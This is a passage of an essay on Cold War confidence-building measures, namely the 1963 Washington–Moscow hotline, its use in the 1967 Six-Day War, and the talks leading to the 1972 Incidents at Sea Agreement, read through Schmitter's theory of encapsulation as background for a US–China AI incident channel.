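# Narrow agreements between rivals: the Washington–Moscow hotline, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the case for similar pacts on AI

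## What it means for an agreement to stay narrow

The Washington–Moscow hotline (1963) and the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) were small Cold War arrangements meant to keep an accident or a misreading from starting a war. Neither limited weapons or required either government to change its aims. Both were still in force in the early 1980s, after the collapse of détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension that had begun around 1969. They are relevant now because in September 2026 the United States and China announced a communication link for serious AI incidents. Can governments that distrust each other keep a small agreement going for decades, and does it do enough good if they can?

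The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva that set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line carried written text, not calls on the red telephone shown in films. The agreement required both sides to keep the line working for emergencies, but it did not require them to send anything in particular over it or to believe what they received.

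The Incidents at Sea Agreement, or INCSEA, dealt with encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had spent much of the 1960s following each other at close range and occasionally colliding. On 25 May 1972, during Richard Nixon's summit visit to Moscow, the US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and the commander of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed a set of rules for ships and aircraft that meet on the high seas. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss their complaints.

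Specialists call steps like these confidence-building measures. These measures use notice, contact or rules of conduct to make the two sides less likely to misread each other, without limiting anyone's weapons. The SALT I accords, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the day after INCSEA, were arms control because they capped missile launchers and missile defences.

The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) kept their original narrow scope, neither growing into wider cooperation nor lapsing when relations worsened. This is called encapsulation, a term from the study of how western Europe united. It is puzzling because there are reasons to expect either change. One familiar expectation is that cooperation spreads, because officials who solve a shared problem find it tangled up with others and end up cooperating on those too. Agreements might instead be expected to lapse because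 of linkage, the practice of making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, openly used linkage in dealing with Moscow, and a government that takes it seriously has a reason to drop a naval agreement when its rival invades a neighbour.

### How cooperation was supposed to grow

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, set out the hopeful view in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. Under his doctrine, functionalism, experts from several countries work together on a practical problem that crosses borders, and the people who benefit transfer some of their loyalty from their own government to the joint body. Schmitter (2002) explains in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* that, in this model, the shift of loyalty makes further cooperation easier, until people expect far more from these joint bodies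 than from their national authorities and a new polity takes over, which for Mitrany was a global one.

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, kept much of the mechanism in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) but changed who carries it out. In his version, neofunctionalism, the process depends on elites such as party leaders, business associations, trade unions and the staff of the joint institution, and the general public hardly matters. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries founded in 1952 to put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Haas thought that such a process could end in "a new political community, superimposed over the pre-existing ones" (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009).

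He used the term "spillover" for the way the process moves from one field to the next, starting with functional pressure. Coal and ore have to be transported, so a common market in steel works badly if each of its six governments keeps its own transport policy. Ministers who want to rescue the market then have to start a joint scheme for transport too. Niemann and Schmitter give a later example of the same pressure. Once the European Community set out to abolish checks at its internal borders, no government wanted to give up its own checks without equivalent protection at the outer frontier. As a result, visas, asylum and police cooperation all came onto the joint agenda.

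Steel firms and unions find that the High Authority now makes decisions that affect them, so they move part of their lobbying there, and if they do well out of it they ask for more. Haas thought their loyalties would shift there too. Leon Lindberg, the theory's other main author, predicted only a shift in expectations. Joint committees also brought thousands of national officials into regular contact, and Lindberg argued that this got them used to looking for joint solutions.

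The last source of pressure to widen an agreement is the institution's own staff, who have an interest in enlarging their powers. They also broker deals in which a government gives way in one field and gains in another, so that no government feels bullied.

For some years events fit Haas's theory. The members of the coal and steel community went on to form the European Economic Community and Euratom, its nuclear counterpart, and they completed their customs union ahead of schedule. Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic, and he predicted a political community before the end of the twelve-year transition set by the Treaty of Rome. But Charles de Gaulle paralysed the Community with the "empty chair" crisis of 1965 and 1966, and by the mid-1970s Haas was calling his own theory obsolete.

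Critics argued that spillover relied on steady economic growth and faltered when governments grew defensive, which gives less reason to expect it between nuclear rivals. Lindberg had already pointed out in 1963 that the original task must be inherently expansive, meaning that nobody can do it properly without touching other issues. The hotline hardly fits that description, because a text link between two capitals works whether or not the governments agree about anything else. Rules for warships come a little closer, since whoever writes them for surface ships soon has to decide about submarines.

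### Seven answers to a crisis

Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, kept the pressures but dropped the claim that they work automatically. Schmitter (1970), in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration*, described cooperation as a series of crises. At each one, governments decide again on scope, the range of issues they settle jointly, and level, the amount of authority the joint institution has. Because scope and level can change separately, a government has more choices than going forward or going back. Roger Hansen, a US trade official who reviewed this literature, quoted all seven of Schmitter's definitions in full, and the middle columns below come from Hansen (1973), *European Integration*.

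| Strategy | Scope | Level | What two navies might do (imaginary cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Increases | Increases | Add rules on submarines and let a joint board enforce everything |
| Spill-around | Increases | Stays about the same | Open talks on further subjects, each as loose as the first |
| Buildup | No new issue areas | Increases | Let a joint board issue rulings on collisions and nothing else |
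| Retrench | Shrinks | Joint deliberation increases | Consult more closely about ships and drop aircraft from the rules |
| Muddle-about | Wider discussion | Real power decreases | Let delegates debate any naval topic but settle no complaints |
| Spill-back | Shrinks | Decreases | Suspend the rules and stop meeting, perhaps ending where they began |
| Encapsulate | Marginal changes | Marginal changes | Update the signal codes and hold the next meeting as usual |

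In 2002 Schmitter described muddle-about more loosely than he had in 1970, as an attempt to survive without changing institutions, which makes it hard to distinguish from encapsulation. The 1970 wording keeps the two apart because, under muddle-about, delegates can discuss any issue but lose the power to decide, even if they keep meeting.

Encapsulation leaves room for small adjustments. Hansen quotes the phrase "marginal modifications within the zone of indifference", which presumably covers changes that no government minds much either way, such as a faster teleprinter on the hotline.

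In his article on neofunctionalism, Schmitter argued that governments look for an arrangement that meets their minimal common aims and then seal it off from its surroundings as far as they can. He called this the hypothesis of natural entropy, and thought such encapsulation was the most likely choice in any given round. Spillover became the most likely outcome only for the few organisations that got through their early crises and began to change politics inside the member countries. He noted that hundreds or thousands of others provide a service and leave their members as sovereign as before. In 2002 he complained that critics who still described neofunctionalism as a theory of automatic growth could never have read the article.

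Schmitter argues that an agreement stays narrow when its members think they are getting a fair return, because they then leave it alone. Members who are somewhat dissatisfied tend to ask for more cooperation, hoping to correct the balance, and those who are very dissatisfied pull back. Habit also keeps an agreement narrow. Its users come to like what they have and will not risk it for something bigger, a small circle of officials forms around it and guards its routine, and outsiders stop objecting. Schmitter did his fieldwork on trade blocs in Latin America, but his account also fits two delegations of naval officers who meet once a year.

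So the "grow or fail" expectation was only ever part of the theory, and if Schmitter was right, the fact that an agreement stays narrow needs little explanation. It is harder to explain how such an agreement survives between enemies.

### Limiting a conflict without ending it

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni had already used the same word in *On self-encapsulating conflicts* (1964), but he applied it to the conflict itself, while Schmitter applied it to the joint organisation. In Etzioni's sense, rivals encapsulate a conflict when they rule out some of the means of pursuing it and carry on with the others, and they can do this without being reconciled. The conflict is self-encapsulating when no stronger party imposes the limits. For example, two navies encapsulate a conflict when they stop pointing guns at each other's ships in peacetime but go on hunting each other's submarines.

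An agreement like INCSEA might satisfy both definitions, but a case can also satisfy only one. If the text never changed and the delegations met every spring, but the captains at sea ignored the agreement, only Schmitter's definition would apply. If rivals limited their means of conflict by unspoken habit, without an agreement, only Etzioni's would. It is clearest to use "encapsulation" alone for an agreement that keeps its scope, and "encapsulated conflict" for a conflict in which rivals limit their means.

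### Neighbours and enemies

Haas and Schmitter wrote about friendly neighbours, so their terms fit the United States and the Soviet Union only loosely. Schmitter's model covers peaceful and voluntary change, and he said it would become irrelevant if one member used physical force to make the others comply with joint decisions. He observed that members of the European Union trust one another not to use or threaten force, and so worry less about who gains more from a deal. Two governments with missiles aimed at each other worry about that a great deal. Niemann and Schmitter add that the theory assumes fairly developed economies and democratic politics.

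"Friendly" needs some qualification. A footnote in Schmitter's 1970 article discusses the "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras, both members of the Central American Common Market. He argued that violence over some other matter does not disprove the theory and may not even make it irrelevant. Still, a short war between two members of a trade bloc is very different from a standing nuclear confrontation.

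The conditions that Haas thought produced spillover were also mostly missing. Washington and Moscow had no common market whose problems could spread into other policy areas. No Soviet trade union was free to lobby for its own interests in Washington. The hotline had operators and INCSEA had delegations, but neither had a body like the High Authority, whose staff's careers depended on the institution's growth. The remaining pressures toward wider cooperation were the demands of the task itself and the effect on officers of meeting their counterparts year after year. If cooperation failed to spread from these two agreements, that is weak evidence against Haas, because hardly any of his conditions held.

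Schmitter's account also differs from these agreements on where cooperation begins. He thought that governments had very little room for manoeuvre in "high politics", the sensitive matters close to sovereignty, and that most international organisations would become encapsulated long before they reached it. The hotline and INCSEA, however, began in high politics. They may have been possible because they met another of his conditions, that governments can separate out some area and manage it jointly, as they can with avoiding collisions or keeping a line open. The European vocabulary is therefore good for describing what happened to agreements like these, but much less useful for explaining why enemies would keep them.

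### Four questions

Whether such an agreement "worked" involves several questions, which can have different answers. It helps to ask four questions about each agreement.

1. Did it stay in force? This is the easiest to check, since a government that withdraws from an agreement or suspends it usually announces the fact. It is also the easiest to pass. An agreement that costs nothing can stay on the books for decades because nobody bothers to end it.

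2. Was it used? For a hotline that means messages between leaders, and test transmissions by the operators are a much weaker kind of use. For a set of naval rules it means complaints, answers and meetings, particularly in years when the two governments were barely speaking.

3. Did it reduce danger? Here the evidence is worst. A fall in the number of collisions might come from the rules, or from fewer ships in the same waters, or from captains who had grown more careful anyway. A war that did not happen leaves no record of what prevented it. The most that anyone can usually show is a particular incident in which people used the agreement and then behaved differently from how they had behaved before.

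4. Did its scope change? Schmitter's two dimensions apply directly: new subjects or new authority count, in either direction, and new equipment does not. Copies need separate treatment. If the same two governments write a similar agreement for their armies, the naval one has kept its scope and cooperation has spread all the same, which is close to what Schmitter meant by spill-around.

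## The Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963–1988

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow were slow and sometimes confusing. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted when making decisions. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) credits the crisis with producing the direct link, though the idea was several years older.

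In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, suggested to American officials a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that Gorkin put the idea to both Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960 and that both were interested. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, then recommended proposing a telephone connection at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody raised it there. The Berlin crisis that summer revived the idea in the State Department, and Khrushchev privately repeated his interest.

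In April 1962 the Americans included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty, and in July the Soviet delegation added a similar provision to its own draft. But Moscow would not separate the communications link from its programme for general and complete disarmament, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *Hot Line Agreements*.

On 12 December 1962, two months after the missile crisis, the US delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The delegation proposed a list of measures, including a communications link, that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Americans did not want to specify in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link, but they suggested keeping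 it for emergencies, such as a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation.

The Soviet Union surprised Washington by accepting on 5 April 1963. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the two countries' representatives on the committee, signed the memorandum on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963), reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the White House called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward".

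### Why Moscow accepted this and little else

In 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss safeguards against surprise attack but reached no agreement. Miller calls the hotline the first exception to the stalemate in arms control. American officials at the time attributed the Soviet change of mind to the missile crisis.

Fear over Cuba must be only part of the reason the two governments agreed to the hotline. The December 1962 paper contained other measures, and both governments were just as frightened when they considered those, but the Soviet acceptance in April 1963 covered only the hotline.

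Since 1961 the Americans had been proposing advance notice of military movements, observation posts at air bases and transport centres, and extra inspections. All of these would have revealed something about each side's forces to the other, and some would have put foreign observers on home soil. The hotline did neither, so it required much less of the two governments. There was also very little to cheat about, because each government maintained the equipment on its own territory and would discover at the next test if the other had let its end fall into disrepair.

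Moscow's main concession was to accept the link as a separate agreement, which it had refused to do nine months earlier. The two delegations then finished the text in less than three months. Neither side gave up a weapon or a secret, so the agreement is poor evidence that rivals will sign pacts that require larger concessions.

### From one teleprinter to the other

The memorandum is a few sentences long. It required each government to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader. The practical details are in the annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963).

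An operator in Moscow typed each Soviet message in Russian on a teleprinter, a machine that sends typed characters down a telegraph circuit and prints them at the other end. Before the text left Moscow, a coding machine combined it with characters from a punched strip called a keying tape. Only someone with a matching tape could turn the result back into Russian.

The coded signal then travelled by cable through Helsinki, Stockholm, Copenhagen and London to Washington, according to the copy of the agreement held by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The circuit was duplex, so both capitals could transmit at once. If the cable failed, the operators were to switch to a radio circuit through Tangier.

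In Washington, the matching tape decrypted the message and a Soviet-supplied teleprinter printed it in Cyrillic for American linguists to translate. The Americans sent their messages in English, and the Soviets translated them. Each leader therefore chose his own words, and the recipient's staff could check the original if a phrase worried them.

Each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters, free of charge, along with tools and a year's spare parts. The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of coding equipment. Each country made the coding tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them to the other's embassy in its capital, which sent them home. This let the two governments share a code without revealing the ones they used for everything else.

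Transmission was quick, but handling added time. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of declassified American documents, includes the timings for a message Moscow sent on 8 June 1967 at 9:48 a.m., Washington time. It arrived at 10:15. A translator had read it off in English by 10:28, the president had it at 10:31, and the linguists finished the official translation at 12:35 p.m. A leader who replied quickly would therefore be relying on a translation that nobody had properly checked.

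The operators also sent test messages. In the first, the Americans typed "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog 1234567890", according to *Ukraine war* (2023), an article by the German broadcaster DW on the link's sixtieth anniversary. The sentence was meant to test every letter and digit, but this version has no "s".

In 1961 Rusk had wanted something close to the red telephone of the films. The planners dropped the telephone because a conversation could produce hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and bad interpreting, any of which might make a crisis worse. They expected writing to slow the leaders down. Keying tapes kept the messages secret, since a cable through four foreign capitals can be tapped whatever it carries. Bernd Greiner, a German historian of the Cold War, therefore can't be quite right in telling DW that nobody could tap the telex as they could a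 telephone.

### Satellites and facsimile

The hotline's cable and radio relay were fragile, and by the end of the 1960s satellites offered a better link. The delegations to the SALT arms talks set up a working group on the hotline, and on 30 September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to modernise it. The Americans would provide a circuit through the Intelsat system and the Soviet Union one through its Molniya II satellites, with several terminals in each country. The satellite circuits did not enter service until January 1978. The two sides then shut down the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup.

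On the same day in 1971, the two governments signed a separate agreement on nuclear accidents, which specified some uses for the hotline. Miller notes that these included warnings about missile launches and other military activities that the other side might misunderstand. This expanded the hotline's role slightly, in keeping with its original purpose. The two governments later created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine notices.

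In May 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed adding facsimile machines to the hotline, one of the ideas from a study Congress had ordered on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Negotiators met in Moscow that August and held three more rounds in the two capitals before reaching agreement on 17 July 1984. The machines entered service in 1986. Leaders could now send maps, charts and drawings, and could send text much faster. An exchange of notes on 24 June 1988 updated the arrangement again.

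The facsimile talks are fairly good evidence of encapsulation because they began after détente had collapsed. Two governments on bad terms spent a year improving a narrow agreement without changing its purpose.

Even with satellites, the hotline was mainly useful in the hours before a war. Its main technical weakness was that it might fail once a nuclear war began. Schelling had argued that leaders would need to communicate after a war started as well as before, because otherwise they could not agree on limits or stop the fighting. A group of Harvard scholars warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and in 1991 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball reached much the same conclusion.

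### The Six-Day War, June 1967

For almost four years the hotline carried only test messages. Washington and Moscow then used it heavily for six days during a war between Israel, which the United States supported, and Arab states that the Soviet Union armed.

On 12 May 1967 the Soviet leadership gave Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were gathering on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, expelled the United Nations troops from Sinai and then closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged letters about the crisis through ordinary channels on 27 and 28 May, but neither used the hotline before war broke out.

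Israel attacked on 5 June, and Kosygin wrote first. His message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. It was the first substantive message since the link had opened, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis. He called for an end to the fighting and urged Johnson to use his influence on Israel. Johnson answered within the hour.

Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, later recalled how unfamiliar the hotline was. In an interview recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the Soviet side had asked more than once when the president would be at the machine. American operators had asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address the premier, so Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The published text, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, begins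 "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so the operators presumably changed the greeting as they typed.

By 10 June the two sides had exchanged 20 messages. Simon and Simon count 19 between the leaders, excluding a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the Americans re-sent over the link. Kosygin opened every exchange except the one on 8 June.

#### A false charge and a slow ministry

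On 6 June Kosygin demanded a cease-fire and an Israeli withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Johnson replied irritably. Soviet newspapers and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the attack, and he told Kosygin to check the claim, since "you know where our carriers are".

An American diplomat in Moscow had already complained about the press reports but had been politely brushed off. This time the Soviet government asked its naval crews in the Mediterranean whether American aircraft had joined in the fighting. The crews reported that none had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Simon and Simon think Kosygin should have told Johnson the result. He didn't, and American diplomats kept rebutting the charge after Moscow had dropped it.

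The hotline also carried messages faster than the rest of the Soviet government could act on them. Johnson had suggested that Moscow support a United Nations resolution combining a cease-fire with a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to respond, and in that time Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, agreed to a cease-fire with no mention of withdrawal, which his new instructions from Moscow allowed as a fallback. Thompson believed that Kosygin regretted this and that Washington would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. If so, the Soviet Union lost a term it could have had because its foreign ministry worked more slowly than the hotline.

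#### The *Liberty*

On the morning of 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet did not know who the attackers were and sent armed aircraft from two carriers. Soviet forces were watching the fleet closely and, after two days of Arab claims that American planes were bombing Egypt, could easily have mistaken the flight for an attack on Egypt.

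At 11:17 a.m. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened. He said that aircraft from the *Saratoga* were going to the scene, that their "sole purpose" was to investigate, and that he hoped Kosygin would inform the proper parties. Moscow received the message seven minutes later. At 12:20 p.m. Kosygin answered that he had passed it on to Nasser. Walt Rostow, Johnson's special assistant, told the president that this was one of the reasons for having the link, and Thompson thought it had made a big impression on the Russians.

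Johnson's account simplified what had happened. The fleet's commander had authorised the pilots to use force "including destruction as necessary" to protect the ship. He had also ordered the aircraft back at 10:40, more than half an hour before Johnson's message left Washington. The president may not have known this, since a State Department cable gave the time of the recall as 11:25. But his basic reassurance that the aircraft were not going to attack Egypt was true, and Kosygin acted on it.

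This exchange is the clearest case of the link working as its designers intended. It seems to be the one the Federation of American Scientists has in mind when it credits the hotline with preventing a misunderstanding about US fleet movements. But an American official had already telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington with the same news an hour before Johnson wrote.

#### Kosygin's warning

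By 10 June Israeli troops had pushed into Syria, and Moscow had just broken off diplomatic relations with Israel. At 8:48 a.m. Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", the Soviet Union would take an independent decision, which might bring the two powers into a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand that Israel stop unconditionally, and said Moscow would warn Israel that if it did not, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". He asked for Johnson's views.

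Johnson's advisers met in the White House Situation Room. Thompson rechecked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military". Some of those present worried that too polite a reply would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm reply anyway, and the two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The times below come from the State Department's list of the documents, *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

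| Sent (Washington time) | From | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Warns of military action unless Israel stops within hours |
| 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Israel has promised to stop; asks Moscow to appeal to Syria |
| 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel is still advancing towards Damascus; the matter cannot wait |
| 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Asks Kosygin to confirm that he has pressed the Syrians |
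| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | Has just been in touch with Damascus; wants Israel to leave the territory it has taken |
| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | Friendlier in tone; hopes for cooperation after the war |

Kosygin's second message left Moscow five minutes after Johnson's first and responded directly to it. The planners had chosen text to give leaders time to think, but leaders could still reply quickly. Johnson's side took 51 minutes over its first answer and more than an hour over its second.

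Johnson also signalled to Moscow by moving ships. Harold Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* contains the recollection of the meeting by Richard Helms, the CIA director. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following it would report the change of course to Moscow at once, and Johnson told McNamara to go ahead. On 8 June the Americans had used the hotline to explain a military movement. Two days later they made no threats over it, but counted on Moscow to notice the fleet's turn and see it as a threat.

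McNamara later summed up Kosygin's message as "if you want war, you will get war". The message itself was less harsh, since it was conditional and ended with a request for a reply, but it was still a serious threat. Helms remembered that people in the room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting.

Much of the morning's argument was about whether the fighting was ending, which the hotline could not settle. Johnson had Israeli assurances that it was, while Kosygin was in constant contact with Damascus and heard that it was getting worse. Washington had no embassy left in Syria, so Helms tried to find out through friendly countries that did. Washington got its answer from the Security Council's televised proceedings, which showed that Israel had accepted the cease-fire arrangements of the UN's General Odd Bull. Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy included this in the next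 reply, and tension eased soon afterwards.

Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point because it gave Kosygin a direct way to deliver a threat. But Kosygin had other ways to deliver it, and the Soviet bloc had already hinted at intervention in a public statement the evening before. The hotline's effect was to speed up the answer. Kosygin had given the Israelis a few hours, and some messages between the capitals had taken longer than that in 1962, so a diplomatic note might have arrived too late.

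The hotline's speed also had a drawback. The KGB officer Boris Sedov had orders to sound out an American official, Raymond Garthoff, about how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened. By the time they met over lunch, the leaders had finished their exchange. Simon and Simon use the episode to argue that a fast link can deprive leaders of information that slower contacts would have brought them.

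### What Moscow thought the link was for

To test whether Soviet leaders reserved the hotline for rare emergencies, Simon and Simon compared the content, tone and urgency of each message with the link's original purpose. They found that Moscow used it much more broadly than its creators had intended. Kosygin used it to pass on information and cooperate over the *Liberty*, but also to bargain, assign blame and threaten to intervene. In their view, Moscow did this because it saw the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, with no special importance.

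Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin also used the hotline to deceive. His opening message of 5 June was vague and could have waited a few hours. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan were already fighting. He had reportedly inspected the equipment before the war and said that he might need it soon. Simon and Simon infer that officials had drafted the message in advance, perhaps to gain time for the Arab armies. The evidence is circumstantial, and much of it comes from Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, who argue that Moscow set out to provoke the war. Simon and Simon concede in a note that the Soviet leaders may not have known how the fighting was going.

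The finding that the hotline was used broadly is more secure, although it depends on the standard used to judge the messages. The signed memorandum says only that the link is for use "in time of emergency". It does not forbid threats, and 10 June 1967 was certainly an emergency, so Kosygin's ultimatum that day went against the spirit of the agreement but did not break its terms. The narrower idea that the link was for calming things down came from the American working paper and from speeches. Bargaining over a cease-fire was hardly a misuse even by that standard, since Simon and Simon themselves list negotiation and joint action among the link's original purposes.

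Their explanation for the broad use is less convincing. They rely partly on a remark that Kosygin made two weeks after the war, at his summit with Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. When Johnson suggested meeting every year, Kosygin replied that the president could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. The remark sounds casual, but Kosygin had left an emergency session of the Politburo, with the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, to go to the machine in person. His side had insisted that Johnson be present at the other end, and his government had investigated a complaint sent over the hotline after dismissing the same complaint from a diplomat. He also did not go on to use the link for ordinary conversation, and it was silent for the next four years.

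### Pressure and protest, 1971–1979

The next known use came during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, when Moscow backed India and Washington leaned towards Pakistan. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and his aide Alexander Haig had drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. In it, Nixon told the Soviet leadership that time was short to avoid consequences neither side wanted. As Miller notes, this reads like a mixture of threat and ultimatum, much like Kosygin's 1967 warning, which had alarmed the Americans.

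There is less evidence about the hotline's use during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The Federation of American Scientists says that the two governments used the link again, but not who wrote or what about. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether the messages were reassuring or threatening.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter said he had used the hotline to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency. Miller takes this from a paper by Leonid Ryabikhin, so it is second-hand. If it is accurate, Carter used the hotline to protest against something the Soviet army had already done, rather than to explain an accident or clear up a misunderstanding.

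Greiner gives a very different account. He told DW that operators had activated the original telex a few times for testing, but that leaders had never used it in an acute crisis. According to him, they used the ordinary telephone in both 1967 and 1973, and the hotline's value was symbolic, as a way of reassuring the world that both governments had learned from the Cuban missile crisis.

He is wrong about 1967. The State Department has published the texts of the messages, many with the minute at which the operators sent and received them. Kissinger's memoirs are evidence against his account of 1971. He and the Federation of American Scientists contradict each other about 1973, and neither provides a document that would settle the question. His point about symbolism is sounder. Schelling also thought the link's existence was useful in itself, because by building it each government showed the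 other that it took the need for urgent contact seriously.

It is harder to tell whether the messages themselves usually helped. Simon and Simon know of 11 occasions during the Cold War when one side or the other used the hotline, but scholars can readily read the correspondence from only one of them, June 1967.

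## Negotiating the Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1967–1973

In his hotline message about the *Liberty*, Johnson explained a naval movement that had already begun, but the hotline set no rules for how the two navies behaved when their ships met. In May 1967, a month before the Six-Day War, an American destroyer had collided with two Soviet destroyers in two days. The two governments signed INCSEA five years later, and were able to agree partly because they left out two of the hardest subjects.

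### Harassment on both sides

For about twenty years after the Second World War, most encounters between the American and Soviet navies took place near the Soviet coast. In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began sending its ships much further out, where they followed American carriers. According to a paper by the historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, dazzled them with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously close while the American ships were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A carrier has to hold a steady course while aircraft take off and land, so a much smaller ship could stop flights by crossing ahead of it.

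The Americans behaved in much the same way. Elmo Zumwalt, who later became the US Navy's most senior officer, played what he called an "extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He admitted that both sides were playing. Admiral Gorshkov complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them, and the Soviets protested most about jets "buzzing" ships, or flying very low over them. American destroyers also practised shouldering, which means pushing or crowding another ship off its course.

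### USS *Walker*, May 1967

On the morning of 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer with the number 022 on its hull began following the American carrier *Hornet* through the Sea of Japan. Three smaller American ships were screening the carrier. The Soviet captain repeatedly turned towards one of them, the *Taylor*, and at one point came within 50 feet of it.

The next morning the *Walker* took over blocking him. In two hours an observer counted 14 approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within 50 feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), also by Winkler. At 11:06 the two ships scraped along each other for about a minute. The collision tore off one of the *Walker*'s radio antennas and left the Soviet ship's whaleboat dangling in the water, but apparently hurt nobody.

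American accounts usually call the Soviet ship the *Besslednyi*. Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, make a good case that it was the *Veskii*, whose former commander, Anatoly Sobolev, published his recollections in 2005. The *Besslednyi* carried hull number 022 when it met the *Walker* in 1966, but the Soviet navy sometimes changed ships' numbers.

Sobolev also explained that he had come so close because Soviet intelligence wanted photographs of the *Davidson*, a new type of American escort, which meant getting within 200 or 300 metres. The Americans thought he was trying to break into their formation. One of their helicopters had detected a possible submarine an hour before the collision, so they could reasonably wonder whether he was there to distract them.

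On 11 May a second Soviet destroyer, the *Gordyi*, tried several times to get past the *Walker* to the carrier. It ended up ahead and to the right of the *Walker*, then turned left. The American officer on watch signalled to the *Gordyi* that it was heading into danger and should not cross ahead of him, and sounded six short blasts on the whistle. The ships collided anyway, leaving each with at least one hole above the waterline.

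Within two minutes the *Gordyi* accused the *Walker* by signal lamp of breaking the international collision rules, which sailors call the Rules of the Road. Under those rules an overtaking ship must keep clear of the one ahead, and the one ahead must hold its course and speed. Gorshkov later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the *Walker* had hit the *Gordyi* while overtaking it. The *Walker*, in its own signal, accused the *Gordyi* of failing to hold its course and speed. Each side could cite a rule because the rules were written for captains trying to pass each other safely.

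Each side also treated the other's precautions as proof of malice. The *Walker*'s captain thought the *Gordyi*'s message had come too quickly for anyone to have written it after the collision, and his crew noticed that the Soviet ship had closed all its hatches beforehand. Gorshkov pointed out that the *Walker* had already lowered its fenders.

After each collision, the State Department protested to the Soviet embassy and Moscow protested in turn. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested guidance allowing American captains to use their weapons. Gorshkov replied in *Izvestia* that it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

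The US Seventh Fleet investigated, held the two Soviet ships responsible and cleared the *Walker*'s captain. Sobolev claimed that the Americans dropped their complaints after seeing a Soviet film of the first collision, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the Seventh Fleet's finding. The two navies had no regular meeting at which their officers could compare film and charts.

### Why Moscow agreed to talk

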